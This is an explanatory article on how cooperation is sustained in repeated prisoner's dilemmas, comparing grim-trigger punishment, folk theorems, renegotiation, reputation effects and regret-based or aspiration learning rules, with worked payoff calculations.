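# Sustaining cooperation in repeated games: grim-trigger punishment compared with adaptive learning

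## What is a repeated game, and why is cooperation in it fragile?

A repeated game is a model in which people, firms or states face the same choice repeatedly, each knowing what the others did before. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists use repeated games to explain how parties can keep to an arrangement when no court or contract binds them. Two shops could each undercut the other's prices, and two military rivals could each spend more on arms. Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem if each would gain by dropping a precaution that they would all rather everyone kept.

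Two mechanisms might keep players cooperating in a repeated game. One is grim trigger, a threat the players settle in advance, under which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. The other is adaptive learning, in which players change what they do based on experience. A game with two players and two moves is enough to show the problem that both mechanisms have to solve.

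### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners leniency for informing on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives an everyday version. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, while Rose would prefer Bill's. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, and each decides separately whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If both hand over their caps, each ends up with a cap worth 3. If both keep them, each has a cap worth 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has nothing and the other has two caps, worth 4 in total.

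| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's payoff comes first in each cell. Game theorists write T (temptation) for the 4 a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for the 3 each player gets when both cooperate, P (punishment) for the 1 each gets when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0 a player gets by cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

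If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets one more by defecting in either case, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do or know what Column wants. Column can reason the same way. If both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns at cheating each other would also be worse than cooperating, since each would average only 2 a round.

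### Repetition and discounting

In a repeated game, the same two players play a single round, called the stage game, more than once. Repetition lets a player respond to a defection in a later round, which is impossible if they play only once. A player may therefore be able to deter the other from taking a short-term advantage by threatening a punishment that lowers the other's long-term payoff (Slantchev, 2004, *Game Theory* lecture notes).

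Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. This is measured by the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies next round's payoff to compare it with this round's. A payoff two rounds away is multiplied by δ², and so on. Permanent mutual cooperation is therefore worth V = R + δR + δ²R + .... After the first round the same stream starts again one round later, so V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/0.1 = 30, and permanent mutual defection is worth 10.

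δ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round. If players do not discount future payoffs and this probability is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and steady cooperation again gives an expected total payoff of 30. Experimenters rely on this equivalence because they cannot run an infinite game. The repeated games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, continue after each round with a fixed probability.

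Players cannot sustain cooperation when δ is low. At δ = 0.2, permanent cooperation is worth 3.75, less than the 4 a player gets immediately by defecting, so no punishment can deter defection. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists heavy discounting and a commonly known end among the conditions that leave the repeated game with inefficient equilibria.

### Strategies and equilibrium

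A history is the record of what both players did in every round so far. There are four possible histories after one round, sixteen after two, and over a million after ten. A strategy assigns a move to every possible history, including those the player never expects to see. "Always defect" is a strategy, and so is grim trigger, which assigns cooperation to every history in which nobody has defected and defection to all the others.

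A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. Two players who always cooperate are not in equilibrium, since either could switch to defecting and collect 4 in every round. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a player who cooperates against a constant defector gets 0 instead of 1. Repetition can therefore make cooperation possible but never inevitable. Results called "folk theorems", because they circulated before anyone published them, describe the range of possible equilibria. According to one version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction. The theory does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach.

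Another weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it can rest on threats a player would never carry out, because strategies need to be optimal only along the course that play actually takes. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from their strategy after any possible history of play.

Slantchev illustrates the difference with a naive form of grim trigger, in which each player punishes the other's defections but ignores their own. If both players are patient, this is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose Column defects once. Row will now defect forever, while Column's strategy still requires cooperation in the next round because Row has not yet defected. Following the strategy gives Column 0 in that round and 1 in every later round, whereas defecting immediately gives 1 in every round. With δ = 0.9, these payoffs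 are worth 9 and 10 respectively, so Column would abandon the strategy. In standard grim trigger, a defection by either player makes both defect forever, and neither can then gain by cooperating alone. This version is subgame perfect if δ is high enough.

### The last round

Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so they treat it as an ordinary single-round dilemma and both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth regardless of what happens now. Cooperating therefore can't improve the final round, and both defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one. Each player collects 10 over the whole game, before any discounting, compared with 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

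This argument, called backward induction, works equally well for a thousand rounds. Slantchev notes that dropping Selten's stricter standard does not make cooperation possible, since every Nash equilibrium of the game with a fixed end also produces defection in every round.

If the game continues after each round with a constant probability, the argument has no known last round to start from. At δ = 0.9, a player in round 500 can expect nine more rounds on average, just as a player in round 1 could, so a threat that deters defection at the beginning deters it equally well later.

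One objection is that all real dealings end. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that backward induction needs only an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that both players know the limit and know that they both know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live a thousand years. The shopkeeper and a customer can both work out that they will never do business more than a trillion times, and cooperation could unravel backward from there. The argument can work even without a limit if the chance of continuing falls in a way that both players can foresee. They can then calculate the round at which future cooperation is no longer worth protecting, and reason backward from it.

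The encyclopedia argues that this asks too much of the two players. Each would have to work out the exact day their dealings stop being worth a sacrifice, believe that the other has worked it out too, and believe that the other expects this of them. That seems right, but it also means that an uncertain end protects cooperation only if the future stays valuable in every round or the players cannot agree on when it will stop being valuable.

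In long games with a fixed end, people do not defect from the start as the theory predicts. They play much as they do in games without a fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Evidence of this dates from the beginning of the subject, in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, doubted that anyone would reason backwards through a hundred moves. In the same comment, he described grim trigger and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

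Later theorists found that small changes in what players know or believe can undermine backward induction. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperation can last until near the end if a player suspects that the other might be following tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that an exponentially small gap in common knowledge of the game's length is enough to make cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know something, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The players in Neyman's construction lack this, although they always know the length to within a fixed margin and nearly always know it exactly. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, obtained a similar result for partners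 who each privately know a deadline by which the partnership must end, and found that cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are closely correlated.

These results prove that cooperative equilibria exist alongside uncooperative ones. They make unravelling a poor prediction of how people will play a long game, but they give much less reason to expect cooperation when everyone knows the game is about to end.

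### Fixed plans and learning rules

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players already have matching expectations. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Rationality alone does not make the beliefs correct. One rational player may expect grim trigger while the other expects constant defection, and their first round will go badly. According to the theory of learning in games, players can come to hold matching expectations through experience.

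A learning rule is a procedure that changes a player's behaviour in response to past payoffs or observed play. In fictitious play, one of the oldest such rules, a player counts how often the other has made each move, treats the proportions as a forecast, and chooses the move that does best against that forecast. If the other player has cooperated seven times and defected three times, and the player started with no initial guess, the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of cooperation. Another defection lowers it to about 64 per cent.

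A learning rule is formally a strategy too, since it turns any history into a move. A player who adopts grim trigger, however, has chosen a response to every history before the first round. Events determine which part of the plan applies but never lead the player to reconsider it, and the plan is justified by the other player's plan. A learner starts with a provisional view of what works and revises it as evidence arrives, often without knowing how the other player chooses. In the models that Fudenberg and Levine survey, at least some players typically follow a rule that is not the best response to everyone else's. They do not count this as a fault, because assuming that players picked their learning rules in equilibrium would assume what learning was meant to explain. They ask instead whether some simple and fairly obvious alternative would do better.

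Hart (2005), in *Adaptive Heuristics*, showed that a large class of simple rules based on measures of regret (roughly, how much better the player would have done by acting differently) leads to rational behaviour in the long run. This behaviour need not be cooperative, because the rational move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

Some rules fit both descriptions. Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player repeats the last move if it gave a good payoff and otherwise switches. If payoffs of 4 and 3 count as good and 1 and 0 as bad, the player keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, keeps defecting after cheating a cooperator, switches to defection after being cheated, and switches back to cooperation after mutual defection. The player therefore cooperates whenever the two players' last moves matched. Slantchev writes the rule this way, as a fixed strategy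 alongside grim trigger and tit for tat. Nowak and Sigmund, who brought the rule to prominence with *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), also treated it as a strategy, but one that embodies a basic and apparently widespread mechanism of behaviour. A player can follow it without seeing the other's move, because it depends only on the player's own last move and payoff.

### Four tests

A fixed threat and a learning rule can be compared on four criteria. The first is whether cooperation starts at all, which is difficult because constant defection is always an equilibrium and a learner begins with no experience. The second is whether cooperation survives the temptation, present in every round, to defect for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The third is whether it survives mistakes, since a player may defect by accident or misread the other's move, and permanent punishment is the same for an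 accidental defection as for a deliberate one. The fourth is how much players must remember and observe, and how much they must work out about what the other will do.

The tests overlap with a well-known list by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the early 1980s. Tit for tat won them, and he attributed its success to four qualities: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily read it. The last quality has held up least well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a tournament held some twenty years later on nearly the same terms, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty, and the top two entries were far more complicated. Axelrod's list also leaves out the opponent, who greatly affects how well a strategy does. For example, unconditional cooperation does very well against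 grim trigger but disastrously against a player who always defects.

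## How does the threat of permanent punishment sustain cooperation?

Against an opponent who plays grim trigger, a player can cheat profitably only once. The player gets T in that round, but the opponent then defects forever, and the best reply is to defect as well and get P each round. The threat sustains cooperation if the losses in all later rounds outweigh that gain.

### The grim-trigger condition

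Permanent cooperation is worth R/(1−δ). Defecting now brings T immediately and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1−δ). A player therefore has no reason to defect if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 1/3. At that value, cooperating and defecting are each worth 4.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 13. If δ is the chance that the game continues, a game at the threshold lasts one and a half rounds on average, so the threat can work even in short relationships.

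The formula compares a one-time gain of T−R, which is 1 here, with a loss of R−P, which is 2, in every later round. Raising T to 5 would double the gain and move the threshold to 1/2. The sucker's payoff S is not in the formula because a player who is sure that the other is using grim trigger never expects to receive it.

The threat is also credible, since neither player can gain by cooperating alone once someone has defected. If δ is at least 1/3, a player cannot gain from a single departure from grim trigger, whether or not anyone has already defected. With discounting, this also rules out gains from longer series of departures, so grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

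### Folk theorems

James Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, applied the same reasoning to games in general. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives every player a higher average payoff than some equilibrium of the stage game. They do this by threatening to revert permanently to that equilibrium as soon as anyone departs from the pattern. Friedman presented these strategies as a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) observed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that they also meet Selten's stricter standard.

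The threat of permanent punishment can also sustain an unfair pattern. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection. Row averages about 3.5 a round and Column about 1.5, yet at δ = 0.9 Column still does best to follow the pattern. In an odd round, Column's discounted total is 15.8 if it follows the pattern and 13 if it defects. In an even round, Column gets 0 immediately by following the pattern, but its total is still 14.2, compared with 10 if it defects.

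Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger theorem using the idea of a minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds to them as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less than this on average, since the player could do better by choosing the best response in each round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in two-player games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff, and that they can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, remark that equilibrium payoffs obviously have to be feasible and above the players' minimax payoffs, but that it is surprising how little else is necessary.

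Holding a player to their minimax payoff can lower the punisher's own payoff, so the punisher needs a reason to go through with it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. Any departure during the punishment restarts it, so the quickest way back to good payoffs is to complete it.

With three or more players the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minimax payoff is 0. But no equilibrium averages less than 1/4, however patient the players are. Even if all three randomise, at least two of them must choose the same option with a probability of at least 1/2 each, so the remaining player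 can match them with a probability of at least 1/4. Since everyone always gets the same payoff, the group cannot reward the punishers without also rewarding the player being punished. Fudenberg and Maskin recovered the theorem for larger groups by assuming that the players' payoffs can vary independently, which makes such rewards possible.

These theorems assume that every player sees every move, or at least enough to detect any deviation. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends the folk theorem to players with imperfect information about each other's actions, starting from the version with perfect monitoring and grim trigger.

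Even when these assumptions hold, Row and Column may cooperate always, never, or on terms that heavily favour one of them, and each outcome is consistent with both players being rational and patient. Greater patience makes prediction harder. In the prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below the threshold, and many others appear as soon as δ reaches it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) quotes a later paper in which Fudenberg and Maskin called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because its predictions are not sharp. The folk theorems are better read as describing which outcomes repetition makes possible than as predicting which one will occur.

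### The harshest credible punishment

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, gave a general way to find out whether a harsher threat would deter cheating when permanent defection fails. Abreu described a set of strategies as an initial path of play and a punishment path for each player. In the simplest arrangement, anyone who departs from the initial path, or from any punishment, starts their own punishment path from its first round, whatever the size of the offence or the earlier history.

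An optimal penal code assigns each player the punishment path that is worst for that player among all subgame-perfect equilibria. If this punishment can't deter a player from deviating, no credible punishment can. Testing whether players can sustain a given pattern of play therefore requires checking only one punishment per player.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that escalating punishments, where anyone who fails to impose one penalty receives a heavier one, can break down when players discount the future. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had used such chains for players who do not discount. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's games, the punisher gets −2 in each round of a punishment while the victim gets 0. To make the punisher carry it out, the players need a longer punishment for failing to punish, then a still longer one to enforce that, and so on. However close δ is to 1, far-off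 rounds count for too little to support the whole chain. Punishments that restart regardless of history avoid this problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest credible punishment is permanent mutual defection. A player can secure a payoff of at least 1 in every round by defecting, so no equilibrium can give a player an average payoff below 1, and mutual defection gives exactly 1. Therefore, no strategy, including tit for tat, can sustain steady cooperation among players whose patience is below the threshold of 1/3, though other punishments might have other advantages.

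Reverting to the stage-game equilibrium is the harshest punishment whenever that equilibrium holds each player to their minimax. Firms often earn more than their minimax in equilibrium. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) analyses a duopoly in which two firms produce at no cost and the price is 2 minus their total output. Each earns 0.5 if they share the monopoly output and about 0.44 in the one-round equilibrium, so reverting to that equilibrium would cost a cheat only about a ninth of its profit. A rival could leave the cheat with nothing by producing 2 units, but the rival would also earn nothing and would need some later reward for doing it.

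### When the other player might defect

The threshold of 1/3 is based on the assumption that the other player uses grim trigger. Against a player who always defects, someone who starts by cooperating gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Suppose δ is 0.4, which is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
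|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| **Always defect** | 4.67 | 1.67 |

Grim trigger does slightly better than constant defection against an opponent who plays grim trigger, but much worse against one who always defects. If the opponent is equally likely to play either strategy, grim trigger has an average payoff of 2.83 and constant defection 3.17. A player with no idea which to expect would therefore defect, even though both players could do better by cooperating and neither would then have a reason to cheat.

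The general condition comes from comparing what a player stands to gain and lose by choosing grim trigger instead of constant defection. If the other player is also using grim trigger, the choice gains δ(R−P)/(1−δ) in later rounds and gives up T−R in this one. If the other always defects, it loses P−S once. At even odds, the player should choose grim trigger if

δ(R−P)/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R) + (P−S),

which simplifies to

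δ ≥ (T−R+P−S)/(T−S).

The threshold is now 1/2, and it also depends on S, the payoff from being cheated. If S were −3 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 0.71, while the ordinary grim-trigger threshold would stay at 1/3.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives the condition for cooperation given any belief p that the other player is using grim trigger. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is δ ≥ 1/(1+2p), which gives a threshold of 1/3 when the player is certain (p = 1) and 1/2 at even odds. The more patient the player, the less trust is needed. At δ = 0.4, the other player must be at least 75 per cent likely to use grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, about 6 per cent is enough, because cooperating risks a loss of 1 for the chance of gaining 17. Andres argues that talking beforehand raises p but not to 1, so the threshold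 for players who can communicate lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

Economists call the strategy that does better at even odds "risk dominant", a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria. The term fits only loosely because their full procedure is not defined for infinite games, as Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) explain in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*. Harsanyi and Selten's theory also gave priority to the equilibrium with higher payoffs, which would select cooperation whenever it was possible, though Harsanyi later reversed that priority. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived the same threshold from axioms about how players should select an equilibrium.

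Even odds are a convention, and real players may consider strategies other than these two. But considering other cooperative strategies would not make cooperation safer. Against a constant defector, grim trigger loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that, and any other strategy that starts by cooperating loses at least as much. A more forgiving player risks losing again each time they return to cooperation. Blonski and Spagnolo accordingly predict that players will forgive more readily where cooperation is less risky. Andres reports that the stricter threshold predicts cooperation much better than the ordinary one in experiments without communication.

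### Renegotiation

Subgame perfection guarantees only that neither player wants to abandon a punishment alone, so both may still want to abandon it together. At δ = 0.9, permanent defection leaves each player with 10, while a return to cooperation would give each 30. Farrell and Maskin point out that the victim might well propose to overlook a single lapse. But if players expect to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters them. A player who cheated once would get 4 immediately and 27 from the cooperation that followed, for a total of 31, compared with 30 for never cheating.

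Farrell and Maskin also find the usual defence of grim trigger inconsistent. If players believe they can sustain cooperation, a single instance of cheating gives them little reason to stop believing it. If they could settle on the best available equilibrium at the start, they should be able to do so again.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if, after every history, no other continuation of the same equilibrium is better for both players. Grim trigger fails because both players would prefer to return to the cooperative phase after a defection. Constant defection passes because its continuation is the same after every history.

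Cooperation can also pass the test if the players change the punishment. Suppose that after a defection, the cheat must do one round of penance, cooperating while the victim defects, and both then return to cooperation. The cheat gets 4, then 0, then 3 in every later round. Cooperating throughout would give 3 in each of the first two rounds, so cheating brings no gain if 3 + 3δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/3. A cheat who refuses the penance gets 1 instead of 0 but must still do it in the next round, which delays the return to 3. Refusing brings no gain if 3δ ≥ 1, which again gives δ ≥ 1/3. The victim gets 4 in the penance round and would lose by letting the cheat off.

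Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible outcome above the minimax floor in this way, with the punisher always gaining from the punishment. Farrell and Maskin had claimed otherwise for mutual cooperation in an early draft of their work. In a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), they accepted van Damme's result and agreed that cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the objection therefore counts against permanent punishment but not against cooperation. The remedy requires the players to agree on who cheated, which is hard when they make mistakes or cannot see each other's moves clearly.

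In other games, renegotiation makes cooperation itself harder. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can sustain a full monopoly price only if each firm gets at least about 32 per cent of the profit. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, no renegotiation-proof equilibrium improves on the one-round payoffs.

Farrell and Maskin preferred a stronger requirement, under which players also reject any continuation that is worse for both than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, this requirement eliminates constant defection and leaves only efficient outcomes. The requirement would partly solve the problem of multiple equilibria, but in some games, including the price-cutting duopoly, no equilibrium satisfies it.

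Other economists have questioned whether players would renegotiate so easily. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated, which in some games allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach. Farrell and Maskin describe two replies based on social norms, by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim, in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original arrangement. In Asheim's version, forgiving is risky for the victim because the other player could cheat again and then invoke the norm to escape punishment. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the offer to renegotiate. Players can deter an offer to return to cooperation if refusing it leads to play that hurts the proposer and rewards the player who refused.

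All of these replies depend on something the payoffs do not determine, such as how far a cheat's promises can still be trusted or whether both players recognise a norm. The threat of permanent punishment is most believable when the players cannot talk, or when a defection destroys the trust they would need to resume cooperating. It is least believable between partners who talk regularly and would both lose heavily if cooperation broke down.

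### Reputation in games with a fixed end

Backward induction removes the threat of punishment from a game with a known last round, but only if each player is certain that the other is rational and knows that the other is certain too. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how a small doubt about this can restore cooperation.

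In the main model, Column believes there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit for tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary player who can do anything. If Row ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, Column learns that Row is ordinary, and backward induction then leads both players to defect until the end. An ordinary Row therefore has a reason to protect its reputation as a possible tit-for-tat player.

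Column risks little by cooperating until Row defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Suppose n rounds remain, Column cooperated in the previous round, and Row is a tit-for-tat player with probability q. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, each player would get n if both defected in every remaining round. Column's plan earns 2 more than this per round if Row plays tit for tat and loses at most 1 in total otherwise, so its expected payoff is at least 2qn − 1 above n. If Column instead defected in every round, Row would defect from the next round on, and Column would get at most 3 more than n. Column's plan is therefore better even when q is tiny, if enough rounds remain. An ordinary Row can share in these gains by imitating tit for tat, whereas defecting brings one payoff of 4 followed by mutual defection to the end. Imitation is better when the end is far enough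 away.

Kreps and colleagues proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Sequential equilibrium extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other. Constant defection is therefore not an equilibrium in a long enough game, which is a much stronger result than a folk theorem. If the players avoid equilibria that they could both improve on, nobody defects until near the end. For the payoffs used here, the formula guarantees cooperation while more than 53 rounds remain if q is 10 per cent, or more than 503 if q is 1 per cent. Kreps and colleagues note that these bounds are loose, so cooperation could last much longer.

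Even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, Row will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Column will play along because the pretence benefits both of them. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a laboratory study by Andreoni and Miller, tested the model directly and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

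The strength of the result depends on what kind of player Column suspects Row might be. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. If only one player has this suspicion, it does not sustain cooperation.

Fudenberg and Maskin considered an unusual player who is committed to grim trigger. If each player assigns probability ε to the other being of this type, a player with n rounds left can expect at least 3εn + (1−ε)(n−1) from following grim trigger, and at most n + 3 from defecting now. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as at least 20 rounds remain when ε is 10 per cent, or 200 when it is 1 per cent. But Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that a theorist can support nearly any outcome the infinite game allows by changing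 the unusual player's commitment. For example, if each player suspected the other of insisting on the lopsided pattern, in which Row cheats in every second round, that pattern could continue too. Reputation makes cooperation possible in a finite game, but predicting cooperation requires knowing which unusual types the players consider possible.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) obtains cooperation in a finite game without any such doubt by changing the definition of equilibrium. Each player chooses a single probability of obeying grim trigger, which applies after every history. A player who lowers this probability to defect more often in the last round also becomes more likely to defect in every earlier round, and so risks setting off the punishment early. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if the game is long enough relative to the temptation to defect.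 The definition excludes by assumption the plan of defecting only in the last round, which is where backward induction begins.

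## Can players who learn only from their own payoffs come to cooperate?

Grim trigger deters players who can foresee the punishment for defecting, but many learners cannot. They try a move, see the payoff, and become more or less likely to repeat it. Whether two such players come to cooperate depends largely on what each compares its payoffs with.

### Regret

External regret is the usual measure of how much better a player could have done. It is the most the player could have earned by repeating a single move in every round, against the moves the other player actually made, minus what the player did earn. A learning rule has "no regret" if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. One such rule, multiplicative weights, keeps shifting probability towards the moves that would have paid best so far.

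In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Defection is therefore the best single move in hindsight, and a player's external regret equals the number of times the player cooperated. Two players who cooperate for 100 rounds earn 300 each and have a regret of 100 each. A learner's average regret can approach zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates also approaches zero. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that two players who use tit for tat cooperate throughout, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the length of the game.

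The calculation is wrong because it holds the other player's moves fixed. Against tit for tat, a player who defected 100 times would earn 103, not 400. Policy regret corrects this by comparing the player's total with what repeating one move from the start would have earned, given how the other player would have reacted. Over 100 rounds against tit for tat, a constant defector has no external regret but a policy regret of 197, because constant cooperation would have earned 300. A constant cooperator has no policy regret but an external regret of 100. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that against some opponents, any sequence of play that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow steadily.

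Judging learners by policy regret removes an objection to cooperating, but two learners who both avoid policy regret might still never cooperate. Arora and colleagues call a learning rule stable if changing the other player's last few moves would barely change what the learner does. Multiplicative weights is stable. They proved that when both players use stable rules with no external regret, neither has any policy regret either. If the other player would hardly have responded to a few rounds of cooperation, cooperating would have gained nothing, and mutual defection leaves both players with neither external nor policy regret.

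Liu and colleagues go further and compare the player's earnings with those of whole strategies, which may respond to the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have no regret on this measure. Neither do two constant defectors, since no strategy can average more than 1 against constant defection. Without further restrictions, no learner can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent, as grim trigger illustrates. Its permanent threat can deter a player who knows about it, but a learner who does not know the other player's strategy has to try defecting to see what happens. One trial lowers the learner's payoff by 2 in every later round, and the learner cannot recover the loss.

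Liu and colleagues require players to behave similarly after similar histories. Grim trigger violates this condition, since a single early defection changes everything it does later. Under restrictions of this kind, their algorithms can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria. In experiments, they found more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt. The stag hunt is an easier test than the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium when it is played only once.

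### Aspiration learning and the price of forgiving

An aspiration learner repeats its last move if the payoff reached a target and switches if it did not. Win-stay, lose-shift is the best-known rule of this type, and with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, any target between 1 and 3 produces it. Other targets produce different strategies.

| Target payoff | Player cooperates after | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
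| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation only | Grim trigger |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Between 3 and 4 | Mutual defection only | Win-shift, lose-shift |

A player content with a payoff of 1 has no reason to leave mutual defection, so punishment never ends. A player who wants more than 3 abandons cooperation as soon as it begins, and two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In this simple model, then, whether punishment is permanent or forgiving depends only on how much the player expects from the game.

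The condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium follows from tracing a single defection. The cheat gets T while the other player gets S. In the next round the cheat repeats a move that paid well and the victim switches, so both defect and get P. Both then find P unsatisfactory, switch back to cooperation, and get R from there on. Compared with uninterrupted cooperation, only two rounds differ, so cheating brings no gain if

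R + δR ≥ T + δP,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when both players are supposed to cooperate again. After a one-sided defection, both are supposed to defect, and a player who cooperated instead would earn less in that round and delay the return to cooperation. The strategy is therefore subgame perfect above the threshold.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 1/2 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1/3 under grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift has the higher threshold because a player who cheats loses 2 in only one later round, rather than in every later round. At δ = 0.4, the discounted loss is 0.8 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1.33 under grim trigger. Cheating gains the player 1, so only grim trigger deters it.

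A strategy can forgive after one round without requiring this much patience. The round of penance described earlier, in which the cheat cooperates while the victim defects, has a threshold of only 1/3, because the cheat loses 3 in that round instead of 2. Win-stay, lose-shift needs more patient players, but unlike penance, it does not require them to agree on who cheated.

The patience needed to deter cheating rises quickly with temptation. If T were 5, a player would gain 2 by cheating and lose 2δ from the punishment, so the punishment would deter no player who discounts at all. Grim trigger would still work for δ of at least 1/2.

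Forgiving also leaves a player open to exploitation. A player using win-stay, lose-shift against a constant defector alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, while the defector alternates between earning 4 and 1. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured the effect with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, a 90 per cent chance of another round and a 1 per cent chance of error. Win-stay, lose-shift averaged 0.50 against the defector, who averaged 2.57.

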